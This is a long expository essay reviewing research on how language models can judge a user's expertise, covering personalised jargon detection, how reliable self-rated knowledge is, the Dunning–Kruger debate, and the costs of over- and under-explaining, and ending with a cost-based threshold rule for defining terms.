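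Training on a reader's own ratings raised F1 from 64.7 to 77.9. If 45% of terms were unfamiliar, errors would fall from about 31 to 20 per 100 terms. Adding a written profile of the reader to the model trained on other people's ratings raised F1 by 0.2, which is less than the normal variation between training runs. Adding the facts behind the profile, without turning them into prose, lowered F1 by 0.4.

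These profiles contained little information, like the short self-descriptions that people type into a settings box. A language model wrote them from facts such as the reader's subfield, number of publications and year of first publication. One began "This reader is a domain expert in natural language processing". Readers did not correct the profiles, though a reader might have added the most useful fact, such as a first degree in chemistry.

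The training also made it hard for the model to learn from profiles. The hundreds of ratings it saw came from only ten people, so it had only ten examples of how a profile relates to what a person knows. These profiles didn't help this model, but one trained on thousands of people might make better use of them.

Profiles did help when the model was trained on only a tenth as many ratings. Its F1 for an unseen reader was 53.4 without a profile and 60.4 with one. Recall rose from 47.8% to 64.2% while precision fell from 60.6% to 57.0%, so the model flagged about 43% more terms. Some of the gain comes from flagging more. If 45% of the terms were unfamiliar, flagging the same number of extra terms at random would have produced about 3 of the 7 points. The profile seems to account for the rest, but the final score was still below what flagging every term achieves.

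The reader's own papers were also of little use alone, with an F1 of 54.6. A tenth of the reader's ratings, nearly 60 terms, gave 63.6. Combining the papers with these ratings gave 77.0, almost as high as the score from the full set of about 580 ratings, possibly because papers show which subjects a person has worked on and ratings show how far their knowledge extends beyond them. Few people would rate 60 terms before asking a chatbot a question, but the result suggests that a small amount of direct evidence about what a person knows can make the rest of their background much more informative.

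A similar background didn't guarantee similar knowledge. When Wu et al. gave each reader's personal model the ratings of the colleague with the most similar profile, F1 fell from 77.9 to 72.1. The colleague's ratings seem to have skewed the model's predictions, which were already based on better evidence.

Some terms were hard to predict because their form offered few clues. Before full training, the model had trouble with acronyms such as "MANOVA", a statistical method, and with ordinary words that have a technical meaning, such as "domains" in geology. After training, it found more of the unfamiliar terms but also flagged common research terms that the reader knew, such as "meta-analyses". Explanations of p-values present a similar difficulty. A nurse could call the word "significant" familiar and still misunderstand the sentence, because in statistics the word does not mean that an effect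 is large or important.

### When a short description is enough

Song and colleagues got much better results from a single sentence about each person. They built ParseJargon, a program that shows definitions of technical terms during online meetings. A language model first lists every term that might need a definition, then removes those the user probably knows. This two-step method removed more of the familiar terms than a single prompt did.

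They tested it on seven interns, who watched recordings of each other's talks. The interns had studied subjects including physics, statistics, civil engineering and computer science, and each wrote one sentence about their education, job and expertise. The second step reduced the average glossary for a talk from 22.6 terms to 9.7 and raised the share of terms that viewers rated helpful from 47% to 78%.

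Filtering also removed some helpful definitions. The average number of helpful terms fell by about a quarter, from 10.3 to 7.6, while the number of unhelpful ones fell by about five-sixths. These comparisons are rough because each version had only 14 viewings and no intern saw the same talk with both versions. A helpful term also isn't always an unfamiliar one, since a person may welcome a reminder of something they half know.

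The type of text probably explains much of the difference between this result and Wu and colleagues'. The interns' talks covered subjects such as quantum computing and earth science, and the viewers' own fields often overlapped with the speaker's. For a viewer who has worked on computer vision, for example, the program can safely remove "segmentation" and keep "remote sensing". The computer scientists in the earlier study read only about fields outside their own, so their profession did not help distinguish one reader from another.

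A description can also help a model estimate how much a person knows, even if it doesn't show which terms they know. In *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4*, Nishal, Lee and Diakopoulos (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of two readers and asked it to list the terms each would find difficult in 64 computer science abstracts. The readers were a doctoral student who had published in the field and a second-year undergraduate who had taken a few courses. The undergraduate had marked 236 terms as difficult and the doctoral student 121. GPT-4 also listed more terms for the undergraduate.

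GPT-4's lists were less accurate. For a typical abstract, GPT-4 listed 68% of the terms the reader had marked, but only 33% of the terms it listed were ones the reader had marked. It listed four or five more terms per abstract than the readers did, and never returned an empty list, even when a reader had found nothing difficult. GPT-4 also flagged too many terms for Guo and colleagues' readers.

The study was a pilot for a tool for science journalists, but no journalists took part. Its two readers had co-written the paper, and they marked the difficult terms. In informal trials, they found that describing a reader's experience, such as courses taken, worked more consistently than giving a rating out of five. Park and colleagues' students rated their expertise for one question at a time, which may be why a rating was more useful there.

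### Other people and newer models

The evidence comes from very few people. Guo et al. and Wu et al. studied the same 11 readers, all with advanced degrees in one subject, and the readers in the other studies were seven interns and two computer scientists. None of the studies included a nurse reading about statistics or someone who left school at 16. This narrow range of education may make background look less informative than it is. Knowing whether someone is a physicist or left school at 16 would probably be a much better predictor of whether they know the term "probability distribution" than a publication count is of which terms a computer scientist knows.

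The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Llama 3.1 and the GPT-4o model behind ParseJargon date from 2024. Two newer studies gave models much more information than a self-description, and the errors were still large. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) reports that when seven models estimated people's knowledge from office chat messages, their estimates differed from the people's own ratings by an average of 21 to 33 points out of 100. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), a model that drew on collections of text from individual people matched their quiz answers 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

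Neither study tested what the strongest current models can infer from a sentence like "I'm a nurse". These models may well predict more accurately what most nurses know, and they may flag fewer familiar terms than GPT-4 did. But if 60% of nurses know what a null hypothesis is, a model given only that sentence will be wrong about at least 40% of them.

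## Self-rated expertise compared with tested knowledge

Even a model with exact figures on how many nurses understand "null hypothesis" could misjudge a user whose self-description was false, outdated or too generous. How much the model should rely on a self-description depends on the kind of statement the user has made.

"I have a chemistry degree" is a factual claim that a certificate could verify. "I'm an expert" is a self-rating, which an honest person can get wrong. "Explain it as if I were a beginner" is a request, and it is no evidence of what the user knows, since a professor preparing a talk for schoolchildren might write it. The model should follow the request for that answer, but if it then records in memory that the user is a beginner, later answers will rest on an unsupported inference.

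Many statements both describe a user's knowledge and ask for a certain kind of explanation. For example, "I'm an expert" often also means "skip the basics". A model can also mistake a request for a sign of ignorance. In Park and colleagues' study, a student who self-rated as an expert typed "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling", a method computers use to decide which task to run next. Given only the text of the student's questions, GPT-4.1 classed the student as a novice, on the grounds that people who ask for "everything" usually know little.

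Unlike a certificate, a self-rating of expertise can't be checked against a record, so its value depends on how accurately people judge their own knowledge.

### Self-ratings and test scores in RecQuest

*RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) compared self-rated expertise with tested knowledge in 515 conversations with a shopping assistant. Online participants first rated themselves as novice, intermediate or expert on five products: bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes and smartwatches. Each participant then judged 30 factual statements about one assigned product on a scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false", with an "I don't know" option. ChatGPT wrote the statements and human experts checked them.

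The participants then played a game in which each read a short story about a shopper's needs, such as photographing birds at a nature reserve, and had 15 minutes to find the one item out of 50 that met those needs. They chatted with a GPT-4.1 mini assistant that asked about their preferences and recommended items. Participants earned an extra £1 for finding the right item, and 39.3% did.

Self-ratings correlated only weakly with test scores. Kostric and colleagues give no coefficient, but they report that many people who rated themselves intermediate or expert did badly on the test. To decide which measure to trust, they compared how often experts and novices won the game under each one. With the top fifth of test scores counted as experts and the bottom fifth as novices, experts found the target 40.4% of the time and novices 35.9%. With self-ratings the order reversed, and novices succeeded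 44.4% of the time and experts 36.4%. Kostric and colleagues call this reversal "compelling empirical evidence" for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who perform poorly to overestimate themselves most.

The game is too weak a test to support that conclusion. With 103 people in each group (a fifth of 515), the 4.5-point gap between tested experts and tested novices is about five winners. The standard error of that difference is nearly 7 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. The 8-point reversal between self-rated groups is not strong evidence either, since it is roughly one and a half standard errors if the three groups were about equal in size, as the researchers intended.

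Knowledge also had little opportunity to affect the result. The assistant had access to the hidden target and explained each recommendation by how the item differed from it, which would have helped novices. The product mattered far more, with a success rate of 68% for bicycles and 29% for the hardest product. Self-rated novices may have followed the assistant's hints more readily than people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable, though the study did not test this.

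Kostric and colleagues compared a general self-rating with success at a guided search. The Dunning–Kruger effect concerns the difference between people's estimates of their performance and their actual performance, so even a clear reversal would not have demonstrated it.

The weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores does not depend on the game, and it is the more useful result. It is also a little surprising, because self-ratings should work well for shopping. *Objective and subjective knowledge relationships* (2009), a meta-analysis of consumer research, found that people's perceived and actual knowledge agreed better for products than for other subjects. Agreement was also better when people compared themselves with an expert rather than with an average person. A settings page might therefore get more accurate answers by asking "How does your knowledge compare with a specialist's?"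 than by asking "Do you know more than most people?"

### Estimates from the conversations

Kostric and colleagues also asked language models to read the conversations and sort the participants into novices, intermediates and experts, as defined by the test. The conversations contained some evidence of expertise, as tested experts wrote longer messages than novices (17.3 words against 14.0) and mentioned more technical attributes, such as disc brakes (9.0 per conversation against 6.8). But experts also mentioned more intended uses, so attributes made up only a slightly larger share of what they mentioned (62.6% against 59.8%). Some of the vocabulary probably came from the task. "Bird" was among the words typical of novices in the camera conversations, and one of the camera stories was about birds.

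The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is the share of people the method placed in the right group. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three groups, so a method that ignores the smaller groups can't score well. The first two rows follow from the group sizes (about 20%, 60% and 20%) and are not from the study.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "intermediate" | 0.60 | 0.25 |
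| Guessing at random | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, whole conversation | 0.305 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, listing the user's technical phrases first, with three examples | 0.417 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.3, listing the phrases first | 0.417 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.3, listing the phrases first, with three examples | 0.213 | 0.154 |
| ModernBERT, trained on 310 of the conversations | 0.524 | 0.353 |

No method was as accurate as labelling everyone intermediate. ModernBERT, a small model built for classification, came closest, mainly because it labelled most people intermediate. Llama 3.3 had the best macro-F1, but it was only slightly better than guessing. Adding examples helped GPT-4.1 mini here but badly hurt Llama, so the results also depended on the prompt.

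Both prompted models are much weaker than those available in late 2026. A stronger model might detect more, but novices and experts wrote in much the same way in these conversations. Kostric and colleagues did not score the self-ratings on the same scale, so the study does not show whether a model that reads a conversation does better than one that relies on the user's self-rating.

### How well people judge their own abilities

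Psychologists have compared self-ratings with performance in thousands of studies. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of them and found an average correlation of 0.29. We can convert a correlation *r* into something more concrete if we assume that ratings and performance both follow a bell curve. The share of people who rate themselves in the upper half and really belong there is then

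1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

For *r* = 0.29 this is 59%, compared with 50% if self-ratings were worthless.

The correlation varied widely between subjects, from 0.63 for language skills to 0.33 for academic ability, 0.22 for medical skills and 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading faces. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of this difference, since people who speak a foreign language badly soon find out, but people who misjudge a stranger's expression seldom do. The figure for languages may be too high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies, reports a correlation of 0.466. Even at that level, about 65% of people who rate their language skills above the median would also score above it on a test.

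Self-ratings also correlated more strongly with performance when they were specific. In seven of the meta-analyses that made the comparison, the average correlation was 0.28 for ratings of a particular ability and 0.18 for general ratings. "I can read a regression table" is therefore probably better evidence of ability than "I'm good at statistics".

Self-ratings may be more informative than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. First, tests measure ability imperfectly, which lowers the correlation. In ten of the meta-analyses, correcting for measurement error raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35. Second, many studies compare people with similar training, such as medical trainees. Chatbot users differ far more in what they know, so self-ratings might still separate trainees from people who have never studied medicine, even if they can't rank the trainees in one hospital.

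Park and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Students from different degree programmes rated their own expertise in narrow tasks, such as classifying molecules by symmetry. On a nine-question quiz about that task, self-rated novices averaged 5.1 and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3. The students took the quiz after 25 minutes of research with a chatbot, which may have narrowed the gap.

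Checkable facts can be a poor substitute for such specific ratings. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each question along with the student's degree subject, year of study and other personal details, and asked it to predict the student's self-rating for that question. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.25 steps on a five-step scale. Always predicting "novice" would have been off by only 0.95 steps, because about half of all the ratings were "novice". The students' ratings also rose during a session as they learned and fell when they met something unexpected, while their degree subject stayed the same.

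As Zell and Krizan point out, correlations show whether people who rate themselves higher perform better, but not whether people rate themselves too high. If everyone overrated their knowledge by the same amount, the correlation would not change. A model that uses self-ratings to decide whether to define a term must also account for this overrating.

### Claims to know invented terms

One way to detect overrating is to ask people about things that don't exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew various financial concepts, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more of the invented concepts, which psychologists call overclaiming, even after the researchers accounted for their actual financial knowledge. Warning participants that some concepts were fictitious did not weaken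 the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming, which suggests that people weren't just trying to look good.

*Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) describes an experiment showing that feeling knowledgeable can itself cause people to claim knowledge they don't have. Researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more expert and were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist.

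Feeling expert increases overclaiming, but real expertise has the opposite effect. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), the same three researchers combined 17 of their studies and found that people who really knew more about a topic overclaimed somewhat less. A model can't distinguish real expertise from the feeling of it based on a user's statement "I'm an expert".

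Whether people claim to know a term also depends on the other terms they are asked about. In *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (2025), Atir and colleagues mixed invented finance terms, such as "reversed index", with real ones. People claimed to know more of the invented terms when the real ones were familiar, like "bond" and "debt", than when they were obscure, like "hurdle rate". Recognising the familiar terms apparently made them think they knew about finance and so must know the rest. Similarly, a nurse who is asked about "placebo", "control group" and "null hypothesis", in that order, could wrongly claim to know the third because she recognised the first two.

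These experiments use made-up terms, so they can't show how often people falsely claim to know real ones. Guo and colleagues had readers try to define terms they had rated, and the results suggest that most claims of familiarity are accurate, at least among researchers.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people who lack skill in a subject also lack the knowledge needed to recognise this. If they are right, self-ratings are least reliable among the people who most need a simple explanation. Critics accept that low scorers overestimate their performance more than high scorers do, but disagree about the reason.

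A weak correlation is enough to produce much of this pattern. Suppose that people guess the percentile of their own test score, and that their guesses are spread as widely as the scores. If the relationship is a straight line, people at a given percentile will on average guess

50 + *r* × (actual percentile − 50)

The bottom quarter of scorers have an average percentile of 12.5. If people's guesses of their own percentile correlate with their actual percentile at *r* = 0.29, regression to the mean will lead the bottom quarter to guess about 39 on average, which is 27 points too high, and the top quarter to guess about 61, which is 27 points too low. If everyone also adds 15 points out of optimism, the bottom quarter will overestimate themselves by 42 points and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by only 12. This pattern looks just like the Dunning–Kruger effect, although the calculation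 assumes that low scorers have as much insight as high scorers.

The limits of the scale can add to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, because someone who scores zero cannot underestimate their score. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their account on such limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replies that regression cannot be the whole explanation. Many studies use one test both to sort people by skill and to check their guesses about their own scores, so a person who has a bad day counts as both unskilled and overconfident. When other researchers instead sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Dunning also cites two studies with more than 3,500 people each, in which a mathematical model fit the data best when it assumed that poor performers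 were worse at judging their own answers.

McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, answer that separating the two tests removes only one source of regression, because any two imperfectly correlated measures show it. They also note that adding an assumption of poorer judgement to the mathematical model improved it only slightly, at the extremes of ability. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) measured skill on a separate set of trials and still found the pattern, with a correlation of −0.53 between skill and the error in people's estimates of their rank. Its analysis found that differences in self-insight contributed nothing to the pattern or worked slightly in the opposite direction.

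A similar argument continues over intelligence. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) criticised a study that had found equally large errors at every level of intelligence. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* describes a reanalysis of the data that used Hiller's preferred method and again found no evidence for the effect.

The statistical critics have the better case on the general claim that people who know little can't tell how little they know. But the cause of the mismatch between self-ratings and tested knowledge often doesn't matter for a model deciding what to define. We can use the same formula in reverse to estimate knowledge from a self-rating. With a correlation of 0.29, people who put themselves at the 90th percentile will on average be at about the 62nd, or lower if people are generally optimistic. So the model should adjust its estimate only a little, up or down,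 when a user says just "I'm an expert" or "I'm hopeless at this".

The cause does matter when people hold a specific wrong belief, and the two sides largely agree on this. Dunning's example is a £100 investment that earns 5% a year for 20 years. The correct total with compound interest is £265, but some people add £5 a year and are confident in their answer of £200 because they don't know they have applied the wrong rule. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that this can cause genuine overconfidence. Reading a p-value as the probability that the drug does nothing is a common mistake of this kind, and a nurse who makes it may sincerely report that she understands p-values. The model should state what a p-value does not mean even if she describes herself as good at statistics.

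### An old degree and an expert in another field

A user who graduated 20 years ago can truthfully write "I have a chemistry degree", but their knowledge may have faded more than their confidence. Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, found that students who had taken an introductory finance course claimed to know more invented finance terms than students in a comparison class. The same happened with a course on psychology and law, and those students still overclaimed more two years later. Atir and Dunning think that a little education makes people feel expert and gives them enough of a framework to invent a plausible meaning for an unfamiliar term.

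The result only suggests what might happen to the chemist, because a degree covers much more than an introductory course and twenty years is much longer than two. What she has done since graduating probably matters more than when she graduated. If she has taught chemistry ever since, she knows more than the degree implies. If she went into sales, she may recognise "oxidation" and "electrode" in an explanation of how batteries age but no longer remember the equations. A model given only the degree could add a few words of reminder to each term, which would take the teacher little time to read. "Chemistry degree in 2006, not used since" would be a far better profile than the degree alone and no harder to write.

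The physicist who asks about p-values is a current expert, but in a different field. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that overclaiming followed people's confidence in the particular subject, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology. A physicist's confidence in physics may therefore do little harm when the question is about contract law, which physicists know is outside their field. Statistics is riskier because it feels close to physics. An explanation of p-values uses many words that physicists use every day, such as "distribution" and "variance", and the experiment with familiar finance terms suggests that these could make "null hypothesis" feel familiar too. Guo and colleagues' computer scientists also varied most in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

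A physicist who asks what a p-value means may lack knowledge that the job title implies, so the model should give the question more weight than the title.

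## What goes wrong when knowledge is overestimated or underestimated

A model given little more than a job title and a question will misjudge some users. If it overestimates what they know, it leaves terms undefined and skips steps they needed. If it underestimates them, it explains what they already know and may leave out more advanced material they wanted. The same answer can contain both errors. A physicist who asks about p-values might get a definition of "variance" but none of "null hypothesis".

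People often argue that a model in doubt should assume less, because a needless definition costs the reader a few seconds while a missing one can make the rest of the answer useless. This argument relies on several assumptions:

- Explaining the basics takes no space from anything else.
- Readers who wanted more will ask for it.
- Readers can skip what they already know at almost no cost.
- Models mostly err by assuming too much, so aiming lower corrects them.

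### Human experts with false estimates

*Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2007) reports an experiment comparing the two errors. It paired 45 computer science students, who acted as experts, with 45 psychology and humanities students chosen for their middling scores on a test about computers and the Internet. Each psychology or humanities student sent their expert the same six questions, such as what an FTP server is and why a printer prints only one part of a web page, and could write back as often as they liked.

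While answering, the expert saw a panel that rated the other student's knowledge on six-point scales. The ratings were accurate for a third of the pairs, two points too high for another third and two points too low for the rest. The experts did not know that the ratings could be wrong, so their position was much like that of a model with an inaccurate profile.

The table shows averages for each pair. A basic statement, such as "HTML is a language in which web pages are written", needs little or no technical knowledge. An advanced one might call FTP a "TCP/IP-based protocol".

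| | Accurate rating | Rating too high | Rating too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic statements by the expert | 34.5 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Advanced statements by the expert | 23.9 | 32.6 | 11.7 |
| Words per explanation | 113 | 113 | 110 |
| Questions about something the expert wrote | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| Questions asking for further information | 0.73 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Gain in knowledge (out of 18 points) | 8.47 | 6.23 | 6.37 |

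The explanations were about equally long in all three groups, so the extra basic statements replaced advanced ones. Students whose knowledge the experts underestimated received half as many advanced statements as students whom they rated accurately. A chatbot could keep the advanced statements by writing a longer answer, but it might not, since GPT-4's elementary answers were its shortest in Joshi and colleagues' study.

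Both kinds of false rating reduced learning by about a quarter. Wittwer and colleagues conclude that underestimation is as harmful as overestimation, but their data can't show this. They tested the two errors together against the accurate rating (*p* = 0.03). The published means and standard deviations imply that neither error alone would have passed the usual 5% threshold (*p* ≈ 0.06 for overestimation and 0.07 for underestimation). The two groups' gains differed by only 0.14 points, but with 15 pairs in each group the margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, which is as large as the loss. The experiment is fair evidence that false estimates impair learning. It doesn't support the idea that underestimation does less harm, though it can't rule that out.

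The students' questions also suggest that readers may not always ask for what they need. Students whose knowledge the experts overestimated asked more than three times as many questions about the experts' wording as accurately rated students, but still learned less. Students whose knowledge the experts underestimated asked for further information most often, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). A reader can easily ask about an unknown word such as "LaTeX", but may not realise that a simple account of proxy servers leaves anything out.

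The experts didn't adjust in response to students' questions either. Their last explanations were pitched at the same level as their first, possibly because students asked fewer than four questions per pair across six topics. Wittwer and colleagues suggest that having to type discouraged questions and that some students may have doubted the expert could explain any better. Chatbot users also have to type, but they don't have to worry about wasting another person's time.

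All the students who asked the questions had intermediate knowledge, so the experiment can't show what happens when an explainer overestimates a complete beginner or underestimates a specialist.

### The expertise reversal effect

Knowledgeable readers may not be able to simply skip the basics. Research on teaching has found an expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners learn makes more knowledgeable people learn less than they would without it. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains this by the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new pieces of information at a time. Beginners without guidance use up this capacity on trial and error. People who know the subject can treat many details as one familiar unit, but detailed guidance makes them use capacity comparing it with what they already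 know.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment in which some readers got extracts from Shakespeare's plays with a modern translation and explanatory notes embedded line by line, while others got only the original text. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. The experts couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the text. Experts may find a definition in the middle of a sentence similarly hard to ignore.

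"Expertise" in this research usually means fluency in a narrow task, and Kalyuga says that even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. A nurse who reads drug trials every week could therefore count as an expert at reading p-values without being a statistician.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge scored 0.505 standard deviations higher, and learners with a lot of prior knowledge scored 0.428 lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with more support would outscore about 69% of beginners with less, and the average knowledgeable learner with less support would outscore about 67% of similar learners with more. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller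 in languages and the humanities.

*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment with explanations of statistics, which makes it especially relevant to p-values. In it, 93 students read an introduction to data analysis and then used a computer program on the subject. The researchers created "experts" by giving some students a better introduction, with more examples and illustrations, and then added explanations to the program for half of each group. The reversal appeared when students were tested on applying the material to new problems, but not when they were tested on remembering it. So even one good introductory text may make later explanations less useful, at least for some purposes.

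When the reader is knowledgeable, these results give a stronger reason to avoid writing an entire answer for a beginner than to avoid defining a single term. Much of the support studied was far more extensive than a clause explaining "null hypothesis". The Chartered College of Teaching also points out that the effect does not always fully reverse, especially when learners differ only slightly, and that some help for beginners does not harm other learners.

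An accurate estimate can also become an underestimate as a person learns. In another study the College describes, psychology students kept learning journals for a semester. Prompts helped them at first, but in the second half they made no difference to learning and reduced motivation. Students learned more when the researchers gradually withdrew the prompts according to each student's progress than when the prompts were permanent. If a chatbot records someone as "new to statistics" in September and that record isn't updated, its explanations could have the same effect as permanent prompts by December.

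### Mismatches in real chatbot conversations

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) looked for both errors in 25,033 English conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, from June 2024. GPT-4 read only the user's messages and placed the user on a five-step scale from novice to expert. It then read only Copilot's replies and estimated the level of user they seemed to be written for. The estimated level of the replies was higher than the user's in 57.4% of conversations and lower in 4.23%.

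These percentages depend on GPT-4's labels, so they may be weaker evidence than they seem that models mostly assume users know too much. GPT-4 labelled 63.9% of users as novices. Nobody can underestimate a novice on this scale, so underestimation was possible for only about 36% of users, and it happened to about 12% of those. Many "novices" may have shown little of what they knew. The prompt told GPT-4 that novices may ask vague or general questions, but experts ask those too. If GPT-4 rated users too low, as it did when it labelled too many terms as unfamiliar to the readers in Guo and colleagues' study, some of the apparent overestimation would come from the labelling rather than from Copilot.

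If each user had received replies written for another user picked at random, about 59% of the replies would have assumed too much knowledge and 16% too little, based on the overall shares of each label. The real rate of overestimation is almost the same, so it mainly reflects that replies generally had higher labels than users. The real rate of underestimation is much lower than in the random case, which suggests that Copilot's replies adjusted to users who showed more knowledge.

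Three of the researchers checked the labels against their own judgement on 150 conversations. Agreement was at least 70%, but on a three-level scale, because people found five levels too hard to distinguish.

Palta and colleagues also compared the mismatches with user satisfaction, which a language model estimated from the conversation on a scale from −100 to 100. Users whose knowledge was underestimated seemed less satisfied, but underestimation explained only about 3% of the variation in the scores. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁶ because in a sample this large, even a weak relationship is easy to distinguish from chance.

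The correlation between underestimation and satisfaction was −0.15 for complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something, and 0.02 for simple tasks, which involved remembering or understanding. Questions that ask for an explanation, such as "What does a p-value tell me?", would probably count as simple tasks, for which the study found essentially no link.

Palta and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, and other explanations are possible. If Copilot misunderstood a complex request and gave a superficial answer, its failure to do the task would both make the answer seem written for a beginner and disappoint the user.

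Users generally seemed more satisfied when Copilot's replies showed a lot of expertise, whatever their own level. But about half of the conversations concerned creative writing or programming, where people can be pleased with a poem or a working script without understanding how to produce it, so the satisfaction scores can't show how much overestimation harms people who want to learn something.

Users also wrote more when Copilot's level of expertise was close to their own. Palta and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement, but longer messages can also be a sign of trouble. In Wittwer and colleagues' experiment, students wrote back most often when the explanation did not suit them.

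### An assistant with rules for novices and experts

To find out whether matching an answer to the user's expertise helps, researchers have to change the answers and measure the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, did this with an assistant that answers questions about a company's software for managing customer data. They gave it these rules:

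- For novices, it should avoid advanced jargon, go into more detail, give step-by-step directions and use tables where these help.
- For experts, it should provide deeper knowledge, use more jargon and be brief.
- For intermediates, it should balance the two.

The researchers recruited 16 users of the software and estimated their expertise from their jobs and experience. Each had ten minutes to answer eight questions from certification exams with the ordinary assistant, and another ten minutes for eight similar questions with the personalised one. Three experts didn't need the assistant, which left five novices, four intermediates and four experts.

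On questions where people used the assistant, average scores with personalisation rose from 49.2% to 56.0% for novices and from 68.3% to 74.2% for experts, but fell from 56.3% to 51.3% for intermediates. Even if everyone had used the assistant for all eight questions, the novices' gain would amount to only about three more correct answers among five people, and each of the other changes to about two answers among four people. The groups are far too small to show whether personalisation helped anyone or whether intermediates really did worse.

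The participants' comments and ratings suggest how a well-meant adjustment can fail. On average, people found the personalised assistant slightly more helpful but also more mentally demanding and harder to understand. It was slower, and its answers to novices were longer. When four novices later compared answers to some of their own questions without a time limit, they preferred the personalised version 79% of the time for helpfulness and 86% for ease of understanding. They seem to have welcomed the extra explanation when they had time to read it.

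The study also showed how a model can overestimate beginners. Li and colleagues had told participants not to copy the exam questions into the assistant, but novices often did so almost word for word. Their messages therefore contained more technical terms than the experts' (an average of 1.97 versus 1.22), and a language model rated them as more expert. An assistant that judged people by their messages would have given these novices short answers full of jargon. The same could happen to a nurse who pastes a sentence from a research paper and asks what it means.

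### A rule for when to explain a term

None of this evidence supports always assuming less or always assuming more. The better choice depends on how likely each error is and how much it costs. Let *p* be the probability that the reader knows a term, *a* the cost of explaining it to someone who knows it, and *m* the cost of leaving it unexplained for someone who doesn't. If the model gets it right, the cost is zero. The average costs of the two choices are then

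explain: *p* × *a*

leave unexplained: (1 − *p*) × *m*

Explaining is better when *pa* is less than (1 − *p*)*m*. Adding *pm* to both sides gives *p*(*a* + *m*) < *m*, so the model should explain the term when

*p* < *m* ÷ (*a* + *m*)

If a missing explanation does four times as much harm as a needless one, then *m* = 4, *a* = 1, and the threshold is 0.8. The model should then explain any term that the reader has less than an 80% chance of knowing. Saying that it is always safe to assume less knowledge amounts to setting *a* to zero, which raises the threshold to 1, so the model would explain everything the reader might not know.

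The next table applies the rule to a nurse who asks about p-values. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Term | Chance that the nurse knows it | Average cost of explaining | Average cost of not explaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Don't explain |
| Statistically significant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 | Explain |
| Null hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 | Explain |

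A nurse probably knows what a null hypothesis is, but the model should still define it. A model that simply follows the most likely guess would leave the definition out. Following the most likely guess produces the fewest errors, but it doesn't minimise the total harm if some errors are more harmful than others.

A user's stated background affects whether the model should define a term only if it moves *p* across the threshold. Suppose that 30% of all users, 60% of nurses and 85% of physicists know the term "null hypothesis". With a threshold of 0.8, the model should define it for a nurse or a user whose background is unknown, but not for a physicist. The nurse's job may still affect which example the model should use, but not whether it should define the term. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, and the model should define the term for the unknown user but not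 for the nurse.

The harm from each error depends on the situation. If someone needs to understand "contraindicated" to take a medicine safely, a missing explanation could easily be 20 times as harmful as a needless one, and the threshold would be about 0.95. A term in a historical aside might not need explaining even if most readers don't know it. For people under time pressure, like the participants in Li and colleagues' exam, extra text does more harm, so the threshold is lower.

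The threshold is also lower when a model is choosing the level of a whole answer. Tetzlaff and colleagues found that beginners lose 0.505 standard deviations without strong support, and knowledgeable learners lose 0.428 with it. Using these figures as *m* and *a* gives a threshold of 0.54, so a model should write for a beginner only if the reader is at least nearly as likely to be a beginner as not. This estimate is crude because the studies covered many subjects and kinds of support, but it shows that a model can have good reason to define one term without having good reason to simplify the whole answer.

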